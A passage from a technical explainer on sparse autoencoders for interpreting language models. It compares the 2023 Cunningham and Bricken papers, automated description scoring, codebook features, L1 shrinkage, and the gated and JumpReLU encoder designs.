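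One of these latents responded to the dollar sign that marks a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Putting "sold" before the dollar sign sharply lowered the latent's value, while mathematical words tended to raise it. Riggs Smith also looked at weaker activations and found a low value of 0.14 on the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation changed the model's predictions mostly for LaTeX-related tokens. Yun and colleagues had not run this kind of causal test on BERT. The latent drew on between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so the autoencoder had not simply copied a monosemantic neuron.

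Riggs Smith checked about 70 of the best-matched latents, spending roughly two minutes on each, so the figure of 600 is apparently based mostly on agreement between the dictionaries. Latents with poor matches were usually dead or looked more polysemantic. After training more dictionaries on more data, however, he found meaningful latents that only one dictionary had learned, so a latent can be meaningful without a good match, though a good match is still evidence that it is.

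Cunningham then replaced reading by hand with an automated interpretability score developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages that activated a latent strongly and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's value on each token of ten other passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

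On an MLP layer, the latents scored higher than individual neurons, random directions, and directions from principal components analysis and a related method. Part of the latents' advantage might have come from their negative biases, which remove weak activations, so Cunningham added similar biases to the random directions. This didn't noticeably improve the random directions' scores, and when he removed the latents' biases, they still scored higher than neurons.

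In the residual stream, the latents scored no higher than the original coordinates, even though those coordinates should have no special meaning. Cunningham found that some coordinates stayed high throughout a passage. A description such as "numeric values" could therefore score well by separating these passages from random ones, without predicting any variation within a passage. When he scored the strongly activating and random passages separately, the latents did better than the coordinates on both. The explanation is reasonable, but he appears to have split the score only after seeing the disappointing combined result.

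## The two sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues reported their work on the Pythia models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published "Towards Monosemanticity" on 4 October. Both teams used a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, but their methods differed in most other respects.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Two one-layer transformers |
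| Main activations | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 dimensions | MLP layer, 512 neurons |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Latents per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate |

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Thousands of latents are too many to read through by hand, so both teams used a scoring method that *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) had introduced for neurons. The score is the correlation between a neuron's actual values and the values a language model predicts from a written description, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

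OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so a low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that GPT-4 missed the pattern.

High scores can also be misleading, largely because of how researchers choose the test passages. Cunningham and colleagues used 640 tokens of text for each score, and a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has only a 6% chance of firing in 640 random tokens. They therefore mixed random passages with ones that activate the latent strongly, as Bills and colleagues had done.

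Suppose a latent is 1 on Arabic script, which makes up 0.1% of tokens, and 0 elsewhere. The description "text in a non-Latin script" fits 1% of tokens, so nine out of ten tokens it fits don't activate the latent. Over all tokens, its correlation with the latent is 0.31. But if half the test tokens activate the latent and the other half are random, the correlation is 0.99, because the sample contains hardly any text, such as Russian or Korean, on which the description is wrong.

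Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Ordinary correlation passed this test, but correlation on a mixture of top and random passages failed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports a test of 300 GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. In the hardest setting, the descriptions had an average F1 score of only 0.56 for predicting when a neuron was active, although randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.

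The method also does not measure a neuron's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same description would score equally well in both cases.

### Latents in the Pythia models

For their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the residual stream of Pythia-70M, two latents per dimension and an L1 coefficient of 0.00086. They tied the encoder and decoder weights because they expected the directions that detect and represent a feature to be nearly the same. Tying also halves the memory needed. It did not worsen results in the residual stream, but sometimes did on MLP activations.

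The first five latents in the layer-1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, give an idea of the typical quality:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

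These scores average 0.31, and one description is worse than useless.

The researchers compared 150 latents per layer with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution, which favors directions where values are usually small and occasionally large. The latents scored well above all the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 the independent components scored about as well as the latents, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives.

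Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. They also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may work less well in those layers.

They checked whether the latents led merely because of which passages were scored or because the latents were sparse. When they scored only random passages, all the scores fell substantially, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers. Limiting the number of principal or independent components active on each input to the autoencoder's number of active latents closed only a small part of the gap.

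The latents were about equally interpretable in dictionaries of every size, including those with fewer latents than dimensions. High interpretability scores are therefore poor evidence that the layer has more features than dimensions. Larger dictionaries did, however, reconstruct activations more accurately.

The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. Replacing the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, equivalent to an increase of 0.47 in its loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

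In the MLP layers, many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer usable latents than neurons.

### Editing the indirect object

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents could isolate a particular behaviour. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should predict "Bob". They replaced "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa", and ran Pythia-410M on both versions. They then edited the activations for the original sentence to make the model predict what it had predicted for the changed sentence.

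At each token, they replaced the activation x with

x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

where zⱼ is the value of latent j on the original sentence, z̄ⱼ is its value on the changed one, and the sum covers only the latents they chose to edit. They measured success by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A search algorithm ranked the latents so that each further edit usually brought the predictions closer to the target.

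In layer 11, editing latents reached a given KL divergence with fewer edits and smaller changes to the activation than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity and not just from learning a dictionary. This experiment is better evidence than the description scores because it measures what the model does and doesn't need a language model to judge the result. But it covers only one simple task and doesn't include independent components, which had been the strongest competitor on interpretability.

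Dictionaries with a larger L1 coefficient could not get as close to the target because they are sparser and have larger reconstruction errors. If we edit every latent, the result is the reconstruction for the changed sentence plus the reconstruction error for the original one, so any information about "Bob" in that error remains.

### One latent through every test

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer partly because they could trace almost everything a latent does. The model had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely.

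Latent 3450 in that dictionary responds to Arabic script. To test this on millions of tokens without reading them, the researchers gave each string s a score:

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string of only Arabic characters scores about ln(1/0.0013) = 6.6, while one containing other characters gets a strongly negative score.

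Of the tokens that activate the latent, 81% are in Arabic text, about 600 times the rate in the training text. The figure is 98% when the latent's value is above 5 but only 25% when it is barely active. Larger values have larger effects on the model's predictions, so the activations on other text matter less than their number suggests, but the latent is clearly not perfectly monosemantic.

The latent is often, but not always, active when the text is Arabic. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and whether the Arabic score was positive was 0.74. The latent does not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but another latent does. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, this latent fires only on the second part.

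**Does the latent affect the output as expected?** In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the score of each possible next token is close to linear, so researchers can estimate it by multiplying the latent's direction by the later weights. Latent 3450 most strongly promoted Arabic characters and pieces of them. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation made Arabic tokens less likely in the researchers' examples. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text that matched the Arabic label.

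The latent does not appear to correspond to a single neuron. No neuron had more than one Arabic passage among the 20 that activated it most strongly. At least 27 neurons have substantial weights in the latent's direction, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

To test whether latent 3450 appears in another model, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted another dictionary to it. One latent in that dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with latent 3450. Both latents promoted Arabic tokens, though their effects on all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23, because most of those effects are small and look like noise.

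The researchers put three other latents through similar tests:

| Latent | Correlation with the automatic label | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (a way of writing data as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Some of the figures are low more because of how the text was labelled than because of the latent. For example, the base64 label also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these four latents because a computer can easily recognise the text they respond to. The four examples show that some latents are specific, affect the output and do not correspond to neurons, but they don't show how common such latents are.

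### The typical latent

To find out, the researchers first set aside 168 latents that never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated a random sample without being told which items were latents and which were neurons. Earlier ratings at Anthropic had relied on the examples with the strongest activations, so he judged examples from across the full range. He scored each latent or neuron from 0 to 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the effects on the output.

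He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't suggest an interpretation for a typical neuron. The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater, who belonged to the team. Neurons are also active on far more tokens than latents, which may have helped him guess which was which.

For the automated scores, Claude wrote descriptions and then used them to predict activations on about 540 tokens per latent, again drawn from across the activation range. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to predict which tokens each latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

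The result on activations depends heavily on how the tokens are sampled. When the researchers reweighted the tokens to match their frequency in ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Under this weighting, nearly all the weight goes to tokens where a rare latent is inactive, so a good description scores badly if it wrongly predicts activation on even a few of them. Neither sampling method seems fully satisfactory for rare latents.

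The 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a small MLP trained from scratch can reach a similarly high percentage, as Bricken and colleagues mention in an appendix.

### The model or the text?

An autoencoder could find readable directions just because the text has readable patterns, even if the model has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

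The scrambled model's latents had a higher median automated score than the trained model's. Many responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe. The rest scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The trained model did better in human ratings, partly because these included effects on the output, where the scrambled model's latents were no better than chance. The evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned therefore comes mainly from their effects and from human judgement, not from the automated activation scores.

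Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a cheaper test from the collection in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), in which a language model judges whether the right tokens in a passage are highlighted. Trained and random models often scored about the same, though the random ones did worse at small sizes. In the trained models, latents in later layers depended less on single tokens, which did not happen in the random ones. (Heap and colleagues write that automated scores had separated trained from random models in the 2023 paper, but its appendix reports the opposite for scores based on activations.)

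The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in a second, separately trained transformer, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. But both transformers had the same architecture and learned from the same data, so the latents could still mostly describe the text.

### What the theory had predicted

Superposition theory had predicted that sparsely active directions, more numerous than the neurons, would describe an MLP layer and make sense to people. The papers hardly tested the sparsity or the number of directions, because the L1 penalty makes the latents sparse and the researchers choose how many there are. But training does not reward an autoencoder for latents that people can understand or that have sensible effects on the next token. The latents could easily have lacked these properties, so finding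 both is the best evidence for the theory in either paper.

They are weaker evidence about the number of features. After the exclusions, the main dictionary had about seven latents per neuron. But larger dictionaries often split a general latent into several narrower ones (feature splitting), so counting latents does not measure the number of features.

The learned directions formed tight clusters of related latents, contrary to the theory's toy models, in which features pushed each other apart and spread out fairly evenly. Bricken and colleagues think this is mainly because features that promote similar tokens need similar directions, an effect the toy models did not include. They were also surprised to find more than a hundred latents in one dictionary for the word "the" in different contexts, because they had expected the model to represent "the" separately from a context such as physics.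 They suggest that a combined feature can predict the next word more sharply, but also that the L1 penalty may favor combined features because they need fewer active latents.

Both teams worked out most of their training methods by trial and error. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations because latents seemed sharper with more data. They also lowered the learning rate, reset dead latents during training, and kept the encoder separate from the decoder after seeing that the learned weights differed. They developed these changes at different times and supported them with "intuition and anecdotal evidence" rather than rigorous tests of each one. Cunningham and colleagues chose their L1 coefficient partly by checking how many latents stayed active. As they varied it, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no bend to suggest a single correct setting. Both teams also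 accepted the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

Nor did either team find a natural dictionary size. At Anthropic, larger dictionaries kept finding additional, rarer latents, even with 256 per neuron.

Bricken and colleagues inspected latents by eye when comparing training recipes, so they were partly selecting for readability. They treated the appearance of a base64 latent as a sign that a run had worked, which makes its presence in both models less surprising. This selection is less of a problem for the evidence from latents' effects on output, because the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects.

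In an outside replication, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of the latents fired very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret. The same direction appeared with different random starts, so he suspected that it reflected something in the model. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, regarded their own cluster of very rarely firing latents as an artefact of training.

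### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman reached a similar result in *Codebook Features* (October 2023) by changing the language model itself. They inserted a collection of learned vectors, called codes, at each layer, then trained the whole model further so that it learned to work with them. At each layer, the model replaces its activation with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Codes are either on or off, so there are no weak activations to interpret.

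The researchers first used a small transformer trained on number sequences from a machine with 100 known states. Each MLP layer had 128 neurons, but some codes represented a particular digit following a particular state, and there are 686 such combinations. When the researchers used codes to identify the machine's state, the average precision was 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's in the MLP layers made the model predict as if the machine were in the other state. In this case, where the features are known, the results support the idea that sparse codes can separate more features than there are neurons.

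The restriction hurt performance, though. With one code per layer component, the model the researchers analysed produced valid moves only 64% of the time, down from 97%. Allowing 128 codes raised this to 96%, but 128 active codes are much harder to interpret than one.

In a language model with 410 million parameters, activating codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%. The model's loss was 2.74 with the codes and 2.41 without them, so with the codes it performed about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Performance was significantly worse when the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the codes. The method therefore shows that a model can learn to use sparse, readable parts, but it gives less direct evidence about the parts of an unmodified model than a sparse autoencoder does, because a sparse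 autoencoder leaves the model intact.

### What one layer left open

Using a one-layer model made the tests on the Arabic latent possible, but it also gave the method an advantage. The model's MLP feeds almost directly into the prediction, so features in that layer affect the output almost linearly. Bricken and colleagues point out that this makes features more likely to be directions. In a deeper model, later layers process the activation further, so a latent may matter even if it promotes no particular token.

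Studying a single MLP layer also can't reveal how features in one layer build features in the next. Cunningham and colleagues began to examine this in Pythia-70M. They took a latent in the last layer that predicts closing parentheses, removed latents from the previous layer one at a time, and recorded which removals weakened it most. Repeating this backwards through the layers gave a small causal tree. This was a single example from the residual stream. They could not reliably train an overcomplete dictionary in the middle and later MLP layers, where they would have had to look for the neurons' own computations.

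It was also unclear whether the method would be practical on a large model. Bricken and colleagues considered an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. Each of its million latents needs 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, for a total of about 20 billion parameters. Since many features are rare, the autoencoder might also need much of the model's training text, and they thought that training it could take more compute than training the model.

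## Correcting shrinkage: gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, 2024

In 2024, researchers looked for ways to keep latents sparse without the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. They first repaired trained autoencoders, then redesigned the encoder.

### How the penalty lowers latent values

Suppose an activation consists of one dictionary direction of length 1 multiplied by a true value a, and the autoencoder gives that latent the value z. The squared error is (a − z)², so the loss is

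(a − z)² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 therefore becomes 0.9. The loss is then 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the correct value, so training shrinks the value even though a perfect reconstruction is possible.

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature value, strong or weak, so weak features lose the largest share. If it subtracts 0.1, a true value of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. The feature's frequency makes no difference in this simple case, because it multiplies the whole loss and does not move the minimum.

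Multiplying a latent by a constant after training can't restore all its values, since raising 0.9 to 1 takes a factor of 1.11 and raising 0.2 to 0.3 takes a factor of 1.5. Adding λ/2 to every active latent works only if their directions are orthogonal. If two active latents have directions with a dot product of μ, shrinkage lowers each by λ/(2(1 + μ)). With λ = 0.2, that is 0.06 when μ is 0.6 and 0.25 when μ is −0.6.

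The penalty can also distort the dictionary, and adjusting the latents' values can't fix this. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and sometimes occur together, each with a value of 1. With the correct dictionary, the latents' values add up to 2. If each dictionary direction turns 10 degrees towards the other, the two latents can rebuild the same activation with a sum of only 1.73, but there is a squared error of about 0.03 whenever one of the features occurs alone. For small angles, this error grows with the square of the angle, while the reduction in the sum grows in proportion to the angle, so turning the directions at least slightly lowers the total loss under an L1 penalty. A penalty on L0 wouldn't have this effect, because two latents are active either way.

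### Rescaling a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the formula for a single latent and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers, then compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the activation. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activations in the first five layers, and almost the full length in the last.

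This comparison somewhat overstates shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the activation even when its latents have the right values. In the first worked example of a sparse autoencoder, the activation (2, 0.5) had the reconstruction (1.8, 0), which is 87% as long. Correcting the latent gives (2, 0), which is still only 97% as long. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measure

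γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x)

This is 3.24/3.6 = 0.9 before the correction and exactly 1 after it.

To correct shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey added a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trained the autoencoder a little longer without the L1 penalty. They kept the encoder fixed, so the same latents fired on the same inputs. When they allowed the encoder to change as well, L0 rose sharply because there was no longer a penalty to limit it. Statisticians use a similar remedy for the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. They use the penalty to select variables, then fit the selected ones again without it.

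Training only the scaling factors reduced the squared error by 6% and the extra perplexity caused by replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions by 16%. Training the decoder too increased these reductions to 9% and 24%. The dictionary directions hardly moved, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between old and new. About three quarters of the extra perplexity remained, so shrunken values can't have been the main cause unless this method corrected them very badly.

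The formula predicts that how much a latent's value rises after the repair should not depend on its strength or frequency. In the results, the correlation with strength was close to zero (−0.08, on a logarithmic scale), but it rose to 0.38 when Wright and Sharkey controlled for frequency. The correlation with frequency was 0.57. The formula explains why shrinkage happens, but real latents overlap and carry noise, and it predicts poorly which of them need the most correction.

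### Separating detection from measurement

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that an encoder must both detect which latents should be active and estimate their values. Sparsity concerns only detection, so they applied the sparsity penalty only to that step.

Their gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent i. With uᵢ as the latent's row of encoder weights, these are

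πᵢ = uᵢ·x + bᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) uᵢ·x + b′ᵢ)

The latent's value is mᵢ if πᵢ is positive, and zero otherwise. The first line is the gate, which determines whether the latent fires, and the second gives its magnitude. Both use the same encoder direction, but each has its own bias, and rᵢ lets them differ in scale. Because they share a direction, a gated autoencoder needs only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one. With separate directions, it would have about 50% more parameters in total.

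Gradient descent can't train the gate directly, because its output jumps from 0 to 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalise πᵢ itself, before the jump, and use a loss with three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, applied only to the gate. Alone, this penalty would close every gate, and the first term can't offset it because its gradient doesn't pass through the jump. The third term does offset it. In that term, x̂′ is the reconstruction obtained by using the positive gate values in place of the latents, so the gates must stay open for features that matter. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it doesn't alter the dictionary.

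For the single latent above, the last two terms are the same loss as before, so with λ = 0.2 and a true value of 1, the gate settles at 0.9. That is still too low, but any positive value opens the gate, and the magnitude is not penalized, so it can reach 1. Features with true values below 0.1 are still lost because their gates never open.

### What the gated design improved

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. They trained the autoencoders on MLP neuron activations in the one-layer model, and on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream in the larger models. A training step for a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

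At many sites, the gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. These pairs from their results for Gemma-7B have nearly equal fidelity:

| Site | L0, ordinary | L0, gated | Loss recovered, ordinary / gated | Latents still alive, ordinary / gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 25.4 | 4.3 | 97.9% / 97.8% | 39% / 98% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 12.3 | 97.2% / 97.1% | 88% / 97% |
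| MLP output, layer 20 | 56.8 | 24.4 | 87.2% / 87.8% | 97% / 99.9% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 97.3 | 55.2 | 92.5% / 92.7% | 96% / 98% |

The layer-20 figures are probably a fairer measure of the gated design than the sixfold difference at layer 6, because most of the ordinary autoencoder's latents at layer 6 were dead. At layer 20, the ordinary autoencoders had more live latents than the gated ones but still needed about twice as many active at once. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claim an improvement at every site they tested, although they note an exception in an appendix for one site in Gemma-7B.

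The percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are. Setting the residual stream at layer 20 to zero raises the model's loss from 2.54 to 19.59, so even an autoencoder that recovers 97% of the difference leaves the loss at 3.03, which is 0.49 above the original. Cunningham and colleagues found about the same increase in Pythia-70M.

The gated design removed shrinkage. In the layer-20 residual stream, γ was 0.88 for the ordinary autoencoder in the table and 0.997 for the gated one. To test how much of the gain came from removing shrinkage, the researchers took ordinary autoencoders trained on the one-layer model, froze them, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This also removed the shrinkage, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the two designs. They concluded that most of the benefit came from learning better encoder and decoder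 directions, which would also explain why Wright and Sharkey's repair achieved so little.

It is less clear which of the two sets of directions had improved. In another experiment, the researchers discarded the encoders and found the latent values with an iterative method similar to orthogonal matching pursuit. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best ordinary dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. That ordinary dictionary came from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents, so its L1 penalty was weak. This fits the idea that a strong penalty distorts the dictionary, and suggests that much of the gated autoencoder's remaining advantage comes from how it chooses which latents to use.

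Part of the difference in L0 may also come from latents that are only barely active. Ordinary autoencoders tend to have many of these, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing them after training might narrow the gap with little harm to the reconstruction.

### No clear gain in interpretability

More accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily make latents easier to understand, so the researchers also ran a blinded comparison. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if each latent was interpretable, judging mainly by the examples that activated it most strongly.

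With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave p = 0.06. The study was too small to distinguish a small improvement from none. The later conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that every rater was either an author or a colleague with experience of such latents.

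### A gate is a threshold

A gated encoder with shared directions is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function. Write y for the magnitude before its ReLU, so that

y = exp(r) u·x + b′

The gate is open when u·x is greater than −b. Multiplying both sides by exp(r) and adding b′ turns this condition into

y > b′ − exp(r) b

When the right-hand side, θ, is positive, the latent's value is y if y is above θ and zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU, a name from 2019 work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. For example, if exp(r) = 2, b = −0.5 and b′ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. An input with u·x = 0.4 gives y = 1.0, so the latent is zero. An input with u·x = 0.6 gives y = 1.4, so the latent is 1.4.

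An ordinary ReLU can't do this because its bias sets both the threshold and the value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference makes the encoder's dot product vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and when it is present, the dot product varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A ReLU with no bias gives the right value of 2 on average when the feature is present, but it also fires on half the inputs without the feature. A bias of −1 reduces this false-alarm rate to 16% but lowers the average value to about 1. Doubling the output restores the average but also doubles the variation, so dot products of 1.5 and 2.5 become 1 and 3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 has the same 16% false-alarm rate and leaves 1.5 and 2.5 unchanged.

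Glen Taggart independently tried a similar activation function, called ProLU, at about the same time. ProLU autoencoders improved on ordinary ones, but in later comparisons they were less accurate than gated or TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity.

### Training the threshold directly

If a gated encoder is just a threshold in disguise, the extra gate and the auxiliary term may be unnecessary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed both in July. Their JumpReLU autoencoder has the ordinary encoder, one learned threshold θᵢ per latent, and the loss

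‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is the L0 penalty that researchers had wanted from the start. Each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its value, so the penalty does not push that value down. For a single isolated latent with true value a, switching it on removes an error of a² and adds λ, so it should be on when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2, and values above it are not shrunk.

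The difficulty is again the gradient. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.2 and takes the values 0.15, 0.19 and 0.31 in a batch. Raising the threshold to 0.201 changes nothing, because no value lies between 0.2 and 0.201. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero, so gradient descent does not move it.

The average loss over all possible inputs doesn't have this problem. Among enough inputs, some will always lie just above the threshold, and raising it slightly switches the latent off for those. The slope of the average loss is

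(R − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of inputs right at the threshold, and R is the average increase in squared error when the latent switches off for one of those inputs. If that increase is less than λ, the penalty for an active latent, the threshold should go up.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope with a straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the true jump, but calculating the gradient uses an invented slope in place of the jump's real one. Their invented slope is nonzero only for values in a narrow window around the threshold.

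For example, suppose the threshold is 0.17, the window is 0.02 wide, and 10 of the 1,000 inputs in a batch fall inside it. The estimated density is 10 / (1,000 × 0.02) = 0.5. If R is 0.03 and λ is 0.04, the slope is (0.03 − 0.04) × 0.5 = −0.005, so gradient descent raises the threshold. A narrower window would contain too few inputs and make the estimate noisy, while a wider one would include inputs less relevant to the density at the threshold.

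Straight-through estimators are often used only because they work. Here, the researchers proved that the substitute gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope, so this step owed more to theory than most improvements to the method. They still found the width of the window by trial and error, and 0.001 worked well across models and layers once they had rescaled the activations to a standard size.

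The L0 penalty sends gradients only to the thresholds, which keep the latents sparse, so the encoder and decoder weights are trained purely to reconstruct. The same technique works with other penalties. For instance, by penalising the squared difference between the actual L0 and a target, the researchers could train autoencoders to a sparsity chosen in advance.

### JumpReLU against gated and TopK autoencoders

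The researchers tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, using the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers. They compared it with gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents on each input. All the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU raised the language model's loss less than the gated design did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. The researchers call JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over existing methods. It also takes less compute to train, because it needs neither the gated design's second run of the decoder nor TopK's search for the largest latents.

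| | JumpReLU | Gated | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity at equal L0 | Highest, or equal to TopK | Lowest | Equal to JumpReLU or slightly lower |
| Dead latents | Few | About 40% at layer 20 with the original loss | Few, with an auxiliary loss |
| Latents active on over 10% of tokens | Under 0.06% | Fewer than in the other two | Under 0.06%, similar to or above JumpReLU |

The original gated autoencoders had many dead latents. A version with a modified L1 penalty, which accounts for the length of each dictionary direction, avoided most of them and reached about the same fidelity.

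The very frequent latents are a more serious concern for JumpReLU and TopK because these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They are a tiny part of the dictionary but a larger share of the latents active on any one token. If 70 of 131,000 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, they account for at least seven active latents on an average token, out of a total below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the possibility that preventing such latents would bring JumpReLU's fidelity closer to that of the gated design, which would mean that some of JumpReLU's advantage comes from latents that are harder to interpret.

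Neither interpretability test found a large difference between the three designs. Five people rated 405 latents and judged the designs about equally interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and then predicted the latents' values from the descriptions. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but this difference was much smaller than the variation within each design. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't measure whether a description holds for new text.

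The gated design was the best available option only briefly, because its inventors replaced it with JumpReLU within three months. JumpReLU stayed in use longer. Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares features with neurons as units of analysis, also uses it, with the same L0 penalty. TopK and its descendants remained in use in 2025 and 2026 as well, so JumpReLU is better described as one of two common choices than as the standard design.

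## TopK autoencoders and dictionaries with millions of latents, 2024

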